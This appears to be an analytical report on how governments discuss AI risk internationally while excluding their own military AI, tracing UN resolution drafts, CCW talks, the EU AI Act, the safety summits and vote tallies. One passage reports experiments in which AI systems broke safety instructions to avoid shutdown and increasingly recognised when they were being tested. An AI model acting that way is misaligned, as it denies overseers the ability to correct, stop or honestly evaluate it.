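# How states join international AI safety talks while keeping their own military systems out

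## What does it mean to discuss AI risk but not one's own military systems?

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in two sets of international talks that seldom overlap. One covers civilian matters, such as the safety of commercial AI models and poorer countries' access to the technology. The other covers military AI and is part of the older field of arms control. Many governments take a full part in the civilian talks but refuse to negotiate over the AI in their own weapons and command systems. Some also refuse to negotiate over the most advanced AI that their companies build. Conditional engagement is a convenient name for this practice, in which a state joins talks on AI risk on the condition that nobody negotiates over its own military or most advanced systems.

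Two meetings show how states discuss AI risk while keeping their own military systems out. In August 2025 the 193-member UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), was adopted without a vote and confines both to "the non-military domain". Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 the states that belong to the treaty agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according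 to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

### What the terms cover

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, and most of it has little to do with autonomous weapons. In a 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gathered governments' views on what AI could do for their forces. Their answers included intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, logistics, training, strategic analysis and peacekeeping, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Only 31 member states replied, whereas 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments are better able to address that narrower subject, or at least have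 more developed positions on it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A program that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strike, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. The CCW's work covers only autonomous weapons, so it excludes such programs. Yet many of the submissions to Guterres singled out AI that supports decisions to use force as an area where dangers such as loss of human control and unintended escalation are particularly present. A state could accept strict rules on autonomous weapons and still keep most of its military AI, including some of the riskiest, free of any rule.

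A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, so it can serve a hospital or an army. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As the technology improves, a promise about frontier systems applies to different models from one year to the next. A duty to test such models before release would look like a civilian rule, but it would cover products that a defence ministry may also want to buy.

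A treaty, or a protocol that states add to one, is legally binding under international law on the states that join it. A non-binding agreement is a statement of intent, so a government that ignores it may face criticism but breaks no law. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is non-binding.

Diplomats often postpone the choice between a binding and a non-binding instrument. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the body of states that has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could so edit the same draft for three years without settling their main disagreement. The mandate of November 2026 again leaves the choice open, as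 the experts are to develop an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The CCW works by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so a single government can stop an agreement that all the others want. The General Assembly also often adopts texts without a vote, but any member can call for one, and objecting states can then be outvoted. Early in 2026 the Assembly approved the new scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as The Pioneer reported in *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel went ahead despite the American objection, which would have blocked it in the CCW.

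The outcomes of August 2025 and November 2026 differ both because the subject changed from civilian to military AI and because the decision rule changed. A third vote helps to separate these causes. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and decides by majority, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, counted 163 states behind its call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reported. A month later in Geneva, the CCW, which decides by consensus, dropped the word "negotiate". The CCW has only 128 parties, so the difference between the two results does not give the number of objectors. The Geneva result shows that at least a few states refuse to negotiate and that a few are enough to block consensus,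 but it is a poor measure of how many refuse.

### How a state keeps its systems out

The least awkward way for states to keep their military systems out of the talks is a scope clause, the sentence that defines what a resolution, treaty or law covers. One such clause limits the Global Dialogue to non-military uses. A scope clause applies equally to every state, so no government has to refuse anything in public.

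A definition can also keep military systems out of talks, though less visibly, and the Group of Governmental Experts has spent much of its time on one. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, pointing out that it appears in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to delete it. They argued that lethality results from how someone uses a weapon, and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or damage objects. The ICRC suggested keeping the word and adding a sentence clarifying that systems without lethal effects are not excluded. Israel and the United States gave this their initial support.

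States also disagreed over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to apply only to weapons that do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, because looser wording might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the work too far. Bruun and colleagues trace both disputes to the states' vested interests in how broad the group's work should be. That seems right, though the worry about guided missiles is also a fair drafting point, because a rule that accidentally covered weapons already in wide service would have little chance of adoption.

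Organisers can also leave military systems off the agenda, as they did at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The summit's closing declaration deals with frontier AI systems and has no passage on armed forces. An omission is harder for critics to contest than a clause excluding military systems, because there is no wording to dispute.

A government can also stay away, or attend and decline to sign. China did the latter in 2024, when it sent delegates to the Seoul meeting of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit series but did not endorse the closing document. When a government refuses in this way, its refusal is public and the other states can go ahead without it.

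The last method is to agree to talks but refuse to negotiate, as some delegations did in Geneva in November 2026. Governments in a negotiation bargain over a text they mean to adopt and must decide what to give up, while in a discussion they can exchange views without changing their positions. Where the consensus rule applies, this is also the most powerful method, because a state that keeps taking part can veto whatever the talks produce.

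Talks without negotiation need not be a stalling tactic. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a "non-negotiated exchange" of technical best practices between Washington and Beijing instead of anything like an arms-control deal. The two governments would discuss cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander present this limited, non-negotiated format as the one most likely to be useful.

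### What exactly a state refuses

Commentators on these talks tend to use the phrase "refuse to discuss military AI" for three positions that a state can hold separately. A government may refuse to discuss military AI at all. It may discuss military AI but refuse binding limits on it. Or it may refuse limits on frontier systems, which are mostly civilian products, whatever its view on weapons.

The United States evidently will discuss military AI, but it objects to some forums and some texts. In December 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution whose main practical step was to convene three days of informal exchanges on the subject. Yet American diplomats sit in the Group of Governmental Experts and argue over the group's draft line by line. And in November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides agreed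 "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The United States has resisted binding limits more consistently. At the November conference, it and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that Yeni Safak relayed. In the expert group in 2025, the United States held that human control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, but are not themselves existing legal requirements. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the law already requires them implicitly. Taken together with Bessent's announcement, the American view is fairly coherent in holding that a human should be involved but that no treaty should require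 it.

The United States is again discussing frontier systems while resisting limits on them. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

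Some European governments exclude military systems from one set of AI rules but support moving towards negotiations on them elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models and exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Four EU members, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, also joined a statement by 42 CCW parties in September 2025 that declared them ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, though it did not specify whether the result should be binding. An exclusion in one text is therefore weak evidence that a government refuses rules for its armed forces unless one has checked what it does elsewhere, because it may intend to deal with military systems in another text.

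### The forums

| Forum | Does it cover military AI? | Can its outcomes bind? | How does it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary |
| First Committee | Yes, both autonomous weapons and wider uses | No, it recommends resolutions to the General Assembly | Majority vote |
| CCW | Autonomous weapons only | Yes, if states adopt a protocol, and only for those that join it | Consensus |
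| REAIM | Yes | No | Each state chooses whether to endorse the closing document |
| AI safety summits | Not in the Bletchley declaration; a separate Paris declaration of 2025 concerns weapons | No | Each state chooses whether to sign |
| US-China dialogue | In part, since November 2026 | Nothing binding announced | Agreement of both governments |

Two entries need qualifying. The summits have not excluded military matters entirely. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, some governments adopted a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. The entry for the United States and China rests largely on American accounts. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the White House announced the dialogue in September 2026, it was unclear what kind of incident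 would justify using the alert channel. After Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work.

Of the six forums, only the CCW has an established way to make binding rules, but a single state's objection can block any decision there. A frustrated majority could take the subject elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention two possible venues, the General Assembly and a process outside the UN like those that produced the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Either route would avoid the veto, but neither would bind a military power that declined to join. The same is true of a CCW protocol, which binds only the states that accept it, so a government does not need to block the word "negotiate" in Geneva to avoid being bound.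 Blocking it does prevent, or at least delay, a treaty among the other states in a forum to which the government belongs, and with it a standard they could use to judge its weapons.

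## How do civilian AI talks keep military systems out?

The scope clause that limits the Global Dialogue to non-military AI took about a year to reach its final form. It goes back to the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy in which governments first decided to create the Dialogue and the scientific panel. Paragraph 4 of the Compact introduces states' commitments for a safe and open digital future. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, the paragraph has no military exception. The third revision adds "in the non-military domain" to the end of the sentence introducing the commitments, and the final text keeps those words.

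The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which does cover military AI. In the Pact's passages on peace and security, governments committed to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military applications. The same states, on the same day, kept the subject out of the Compact. Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military uses and the problems that civilian AI raises, and the 2024 texts already follow that pattern.

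### The drafts of resolution 79/325

Resolution 79/325 set the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the talks that produced it. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised governments' views on 28 February, has no military limit. It described a Panel that would look ahead and give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies, a role broad enough to include AI for command systems. Governments then went through a first full draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

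By 4 June, the preamble to the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* recalled that the Compact sets out actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". Those words describe the older agreement and leave open whether the same limit applies to the two new bodies. A government that wanted the Panel to examine military AI could have argued that the new resolution set its own mandate and excluded nothing. Its opponents could have replied that bodies created by the Compact inherit the Compact's limits.

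Observers at the time read the draft differently. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, treated the second revision as already limiting both bodies to non-military applications. *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from the digital diplomacy service Digital Watch, listed an explicit non-military clarification among the changes new to the third revision.

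The next draft, dated 24 June, excluded military AI from the resolution itself. According to the United Nations' third revision, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The change keeps the resolution's standards from applying to military programmes. For example, one of the Dialogue's topics is the "robust human oversight" of AI systems. After the change, no government could quote that phrase against another's weapons programme and claim that the General Assembly had meant it to apply there.

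But the new sentence was about the resolution and did not mention the later work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The same draft allowed the Panel to set up working groups and consult outside experts. Its members could have formed a group on AI in military command and argued that "focuses on" did not exclude other topics.

The United Nations' fourth revision of the draft resolution, dated 17 July, limits both the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to non-military AI. The limit now covers everything the two bodies do, including the Panel's annual report, its shorter briefs and its working groups. The Dialogue's co-chairs would exceed their mandate if they put military AI on the programme, and any delegation could cite the revision's wording to prove it. The draft also replaced the phrase about "development or use" with a reference to AI "for military purposes", which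 probably changes little because the shorter wording is at least as broad.

It is unclear which governments asked for the tighter wording. In June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, told delegations that the second revision drew on member states' proposed edits and on "bridging proposals" meant to narrow their differences. Neither the letter nor the drafts name a state. GPD reported that the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China would not support the text as it stood in mid-June, but their stated objections concerned help for developing countries and the primacy of governments over other participants, not armed forces. None of these documents shows that the main military powers asked for the tighter wording.

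The military exclusion caused no visible trouble once it was in the draft. Chan Valverde's *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025) of 17 July put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline, here 1 p.m. the next day. Some state evidently objected, because a blog's copy of the UN's document list, *AI governance cooperation* (2025), dates a fifth revision to 1 August, and the Assembly adopted the resolution only on 26 August. The adopted text differs from the fourth revision in several places, but the only change to the military clause is from "this resolution" to "the present resolution".

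One passage that did change covers what the Dialogue should produce. The June draft called for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the July draft called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides only for "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". Even after excluding military AI, governments were reluctant to negotiate about other AI.

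The clause's one formal weakness is its place in the preamble, which gives the resolution's background, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that contain its decisions. Since a preamble mainly helps readers interpret those decisions, an advocate of a wider mandate could argue that paragraph 1 requires the Panel to assess the risks of AI without exception. The argument would be weak against such explicit wording. It would also be imprudent, because the Assembly may decide at its 2027 review of the Compact whether the two bodies continue.

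### A 2024 resolution and two European texts

The Assembly had already used a similar device in resolution 78/265 of March 2024, its first on AI. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 states co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an article published for the American Society of International Law. The sixth paragraph of the preamble sets the limit by defining "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" as systems "in the non-military domain". The limit applies in every later paragraph that uses the term, so a reader who skips the preamble will not notice it.

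The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told reporters that all 193 members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". That choice did not cover military AI. The United States was then collecting signatures for its Political Declaration on military AI, which it had drafted alone and which 54 countries supported. It thus handled civilian AI in a text open to the whole UN while controlling the wording of the text on military AI. Neither text was binding. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, which addresses military AI, likewise excludes civilian AI.

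The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI in May 2024. Article 3(4) of this Framework Convention reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The negotiators had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from all of its work in almost the same words.

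The negotiators had more choice about national security, which the statute does not exclude. Article 3(2) provides that a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. A government may therefore apply the convention to its intelligence services, but if it does not, it accepts these conditions, which are absent from the sentence on defence.

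The statute is also less of a barrier than it seems. The European Convention on Human Rights, another Council of Europe treaty, applies to soldiers in some circumstances. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held Britain answerable for civilians killed during its forces' security operations in Basra. A person harmed by a defence ministry's use of AI might therefore have a claim under the human rights convention, even though the AI convention would not help them.

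The European Union's AI Act (2024) binds companies and public bodies directly. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not the system has been modified and regardless of what type of entity sells or uses it, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army.

Recital 24 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explains why the Act excludes military systems. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy follows separate rules, under which governments normally decide unanimously and cannot pass ordinary EU legislation. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is a poor basis for regulating how armies fight. The recital adds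 that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. No treaty on the subject existed at the time, so the recital leaves military AI to general rules of international law and to negotiations that had not yet produced an agreement.

The EU's limited powers explain much, but not all, of why it excludes military systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. Member governments widened the exemption to defence and national security in their agreed position of December 2022. The EU has also set a rule on autonomous weapons where it controls funding. Its 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund denies grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage people.

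Article 11 of the UN Charter expressly allows the General Assembly to consider disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and the Assembly does so every autumn. The Charter therefore did not require members to limit the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI. They made a political choice about where to discuss military AI.

### One model with two customers

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model and sells the same version to a public hospital and a defence ministry, both in an EU country that has joined the Council of Europe's convention. The hospital uses the model to write discharge letters and to rank emergency patients by urgency. The ministry uses it to plan supply deliveries and to rank possible targets. The case is realistic because armed forces already buy commercial models.

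| Text | The company's work on the model | The hospital's use | The ministry's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | Covered as far as the model counts as non-military; not binding | Covered; not binding | Not covered |
| Resolution 79/325 | The Panel may assess the model and the Dialogue may discuss it | The same | Outside the mandate of both |
| Council of Europe convention | The government must address the risks, but most research before release is exempt | Covered; binding on the government | Not covered |
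| EU AI Act | Binding duties on the company | Binding duties, heaviest for ranking patients | Not covered, unless the purpose is civilian |

All four texts cover the hospital's use of the model but not the military's use of it to rank targets. They differ most in how they treat the model before either customer uses it.

The AI Act goes furthest, requiring the company to document the model and give information to businesses that build on it. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties still apply when the company also sells the model to the military. According to recital 24, the Act covers a system that a company markets for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one. The ministry therefore receives a model that its maker had to examine under civilian law, but armed forces can use such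 a system for military purposes without meeting the Act's requirements.

If the company instead builds a separate targeting system and sells it only to the ministry, Article 2(3) exempts that system entirely. It is less certain whether the article also exempts an underlying model made solely for the ministry, because the exemption refers to AI systems and the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The model is not exempt if the company also sells it to hospitals.

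The exclusions depend on a system's purpose, not its danger. Using AI to plan blanket deliveries to a barracks is about as harmless as using it to plan bandage deliveries to a hospital ward, yet the AI Act exempts only the military use. The Act also exempts AI that ranks military targets, which might kill the people on the list, but covers AI that ranks hospital patients. It classes the ranking of patients as high-risk, with strict duties that have yet to take effect.

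A system's purpose can also bring it back under the law. If the army lends its planning tool to a civilian agency during a flood, recital 24 places the tool within the Act during that use, and whoever uses it must ensure that it complies. An army hospital is harder to classify. Doctors there may use the same program to treat local civilians, which looks like a civilian purpose, and to treat wounded soldiers during a military operation, which looks like a military one. Under the Council of Europe's convention, the whole hospital might count as a matter "relating to national defence". None of the four texts defines what makes a purpose military, so the ministry that wants the exemption will often make the first decision.

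In June 2025, GPD warned that the UN limit could exclude many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military applications, that affect human rights. The adopted wording is somewhat reassuring. It excludes AI "for military purposes", so the Panel can still study a face-recognition program that police use, even if soldiers use it too. The greater danger is probably that a co-chair who wants to avoid a quarrel could treat any dual-use system as too close to military use, since no rule obliges the Panel or the Dialogue to take it up.

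The clause excluding military systems limits obligations more than it limits the spread of knowledge. If the Panel finds that a model invents entries in medical records, officers at the ministry can read the finding and draw their own conclusions about intelligence summaries. The clause only stops the Panel from drawing those conclusions itself.

### Leaving military AI off the agenda

Hosts of the AI safety summits got a similar result without an exclusion clause. The Bletchley declaration of November 2023, which 28 states and the EU endorsed, says the most serious dangers arise at the "frontier" of AI and include misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity risks. Its concern with testing would cover the company's model, whoever bought it, if the model were capable enough. But the declaration deals with what developers build and how others might misuse it, and does not address a defence ministry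 that uses the model as intended.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers came closer to the subject of weapons. They recognised in their statement that advanced models might help "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Limiting the concern to non-state actors left out governments' own weapons programmes. There is a reasonable case for that limit, since treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons for states and the new worry was that amateurs might acquire them. Still, governments at the summits treated AI as a security problem when others might misuse it, and left their own forces' use of it to other meetings, such as the REAIM meeting on military AI that South Korea hosted in September 2024.

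An agenda is easier to change than a scope clause, because each host writes a new one. France built the Paris summit of February 2025 around AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The summit covered military AI only in a separate declaration on human control of weapons, dated 11 February, the summit's last day. A government could endorse either the summit's main statement or the weapons declaration without endorsing the other. In the example of the two customers, the weapons declaration would apply to the ministry only if it built the model into a weapon system. Using the model to rank targets for an officer to consider might well fall outside it.

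About 60 signatories, including China, supported the main Paris statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain complained that the text had too little about security, rather than that it reached too far into defence, so its refusal is a poor example of a state guarding its military systems.

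Britain's refusal is poor evidence of conditional engagement, because its objection about "national security" may not have been about its own armed forces. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute, and described its main concerns as cyberattacks, crime and help with chemical and biological weapons. These are dangers from hostile users of AI, so a statement might have fully met the British objection without mentioning the British armed forces. The refusal does show that "national security" can be a reason for wanting more in a civilian text as well as less.

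The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from security of any kind. India organised it around seven themes, including skills, science, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, and wider access to computing resources. None of the themes was defence. This emphasis suited many participants, because governments with few advanced weapons and little computing power have good reason to focus on access to computing power. In a foreword to the scientific report presented at the summit, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Governments that wanted to discuss military AI could do so at the third REAIM summit, which had been postponed from September 2025 to the same month.

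It is hard to tell how deliberate the exclusion was, because the hosts never wrote it down. A summit lasts only a few days, and an organiser may leave out a subject because experts elsewhere have worked on it for a decade. The UN drafts are firmer evidence of intent, because governments revised the same sentence to make it stricter.

### What the two scientific reports cover

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific assessment of AI risk. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. The report has no chapter on military use, and its executive summary does not mention armed forces, although its scope could include them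 because they can also use general-purpose models.

The summary discusses weapons and hostile states under the heading of malicious use. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They also report that state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Some of those attackers may well serve in or work for a country's armed forces. The summary treats them as a threat to others, so it does not discuss how a government should control the AI that its own cyber units use.

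The UN Panel issued its first assessment on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is broader in subject than the Bletchley series. Its chapters cover science, health, education, the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety. None is about armed forces, and the executive summary does not mention them. Where the summary warns of catastrophic misuse, it refers to "novice private actors".

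The Panel's members come from many of the countries whose armed forces the clause protects. The 40 include two nationals each from China and the United States, and one each from Israel and Russia. Members serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments, which would be harder to sustain if the Panel had to judge how those governments use AI in war. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the clause.

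Several of the Panel's findings would still matter to a defence ministry. The members conclude that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They cite laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and note that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less trustworthy. An officer deciding whether to rely on a model that ranks targets would want to know all of this, and also how such failures unfold in battle, where an enemy is trying to deceive the system. A body limited to the non-military domain cannot investigate how they unfold in battle.

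The two reports cover different parts of civilian AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to frontier risks, partly to complement the UN Panel, which looks at wider social effects. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the first project, also co-chairs the Panel. Neither project covers military AI. The nearest counterpart that Bruun and colleagues describe is *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by an independent commission that the first REAIM summit set up. The commission's task was to recommend what governments and others should do about military AI, whereas the Panel's mandate is to assess the evidence every year without prescribing policy.

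## How do states vote when the UN takes up military AI?

The General Assembly addresses military AI in separate resolutions that begin in its First Committee. All 193 members sit on the committee, which votes on drafts in October and November. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes on them again, usually in December. By the end of 2025, the Assembly had adopted resolutions on military AI in general, autonomous weapons, and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

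### What the resolutions ask for

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general, Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), places few demands on states. Four of its nine numbered paragraphs only encourage governments or UN offices to act, for example by assessing the technology's effects or holding exchanges about its responsible use. Another affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, which the preamble describes as running from "pre-design" to decommissioning. No paragraph calls on governments to refrain from building or using anything. The main practical step was a request that Secretary-General Guterres collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which led to his report of June 2025.

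The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that resolution and its successor, 80/58 of December 2025. The second resolution replaced the written exercise with three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Afterwards the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to give the First Committee a "written factual summary", a format that leaves little room for recommendations.

Resolution 80/57, also adopted in December 2025, deals with autonomous weapons and comes closer to calling for a treaty. Austria and about 30 other states sponsored it. It calls on the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it does not open those negotiations or specify whether the instrument should be legally binding.

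The nuclear resolution was new in 2025. Mexico and other states proposed it out of concern that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution covers command, control and communications systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) explains that many experts fear false or corrupted data in such a network could lead to a hasty launch decision. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

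Although worded more strongly, this demand has no more legal force than the encouragements in resolution 79/239. On disarmament, the Assembly can only make recommendations to its members. It can make decisions about the UN's own work, however, so the Geneva exchanges went ahead even though five states had voted against the resolution. Those five did not have to attend. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to any limit on its armed forces, so a yes vote is poor evidence that a government would accept a treaty.

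### The votes from 2024 to 2026

Each count below gives the votes for, the votes against and the abstentions, in that order.

| Subject and year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 165-2-6 | Adopted on 24 December |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 161-3-13 | 166 in favour |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |
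| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163-5-9 | Expected in December |

The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* gives the 2024 committee count on military AI, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the one on autonomous weapons. For 2025, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists both stages. Klare gives 166 rather than 163 votes in favour of the military AI text in committee, but the two sources agree on the votes against and the abstentions.

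The committee and plenary counts differ partly because some delegations miss the first vote. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support for the autonomous weapons text in the plenary, raising the total from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Counts from different years are therefore comparable only if they all come from the committee or all come from the plenary.

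In the General Assembly plenary on 1 December 2025, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against resolution 80/58 on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The same five states and Belarus voted against resolution 80/57, while Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

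Poland and Türkiye had co-sponsored resolution 80/58 on military AI, so a general dislike of the subject does not explain their abstentions on 80/57, the resolution on autonomous weapons. One difference between the two texts is that 80/58 led only to discussions, whereas 80/57 mentioned future negotiations. The Assembly also voted separately on single paragraphs of 80/57. The paragraph encouraging further exchanges passed by 147 votes to 0, with 10 abstentions, while the paragraph that looks ahead to negotiations passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. None of the six states that opposed the whole resolution voted against further exchanges, though some may have abstained or not voted, since about 20 fewer states took part in that vote than in the vote on the whole text.

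The committee's votes on 80/58 suggest the same thing. Five states opposed the resolution as a whole, but only three voted against the paragraph convening the Geneva exchanges, so at least two of the five did not vote against holding them.

In October 2026 the committee's resolution on autonomous weapons went further and urged states to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and the nine abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The number in favour rose from 156 to 163, but because more states took part, the share in favour stayed at about 92 per cent, even with the stronger wording.

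The nuclear text divided states far more. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the plenary. Six of these nine have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

### Why the United States changed its vote

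In 2024 the United States voted for the resolutions on military AI and on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted against the successors to both and against the new nuclear resolution. Explaining its vote on military AI, the American delegation said the resolution risked starting down a path toward "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare reports.

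The text changed slightly between the two votes, from requesting a report to convening a meeting. In his report, Guterres had also recommended steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The American delegation had some reason to expect that the three-day meeting would lead to more, although a process of discussion falls far short of central control.

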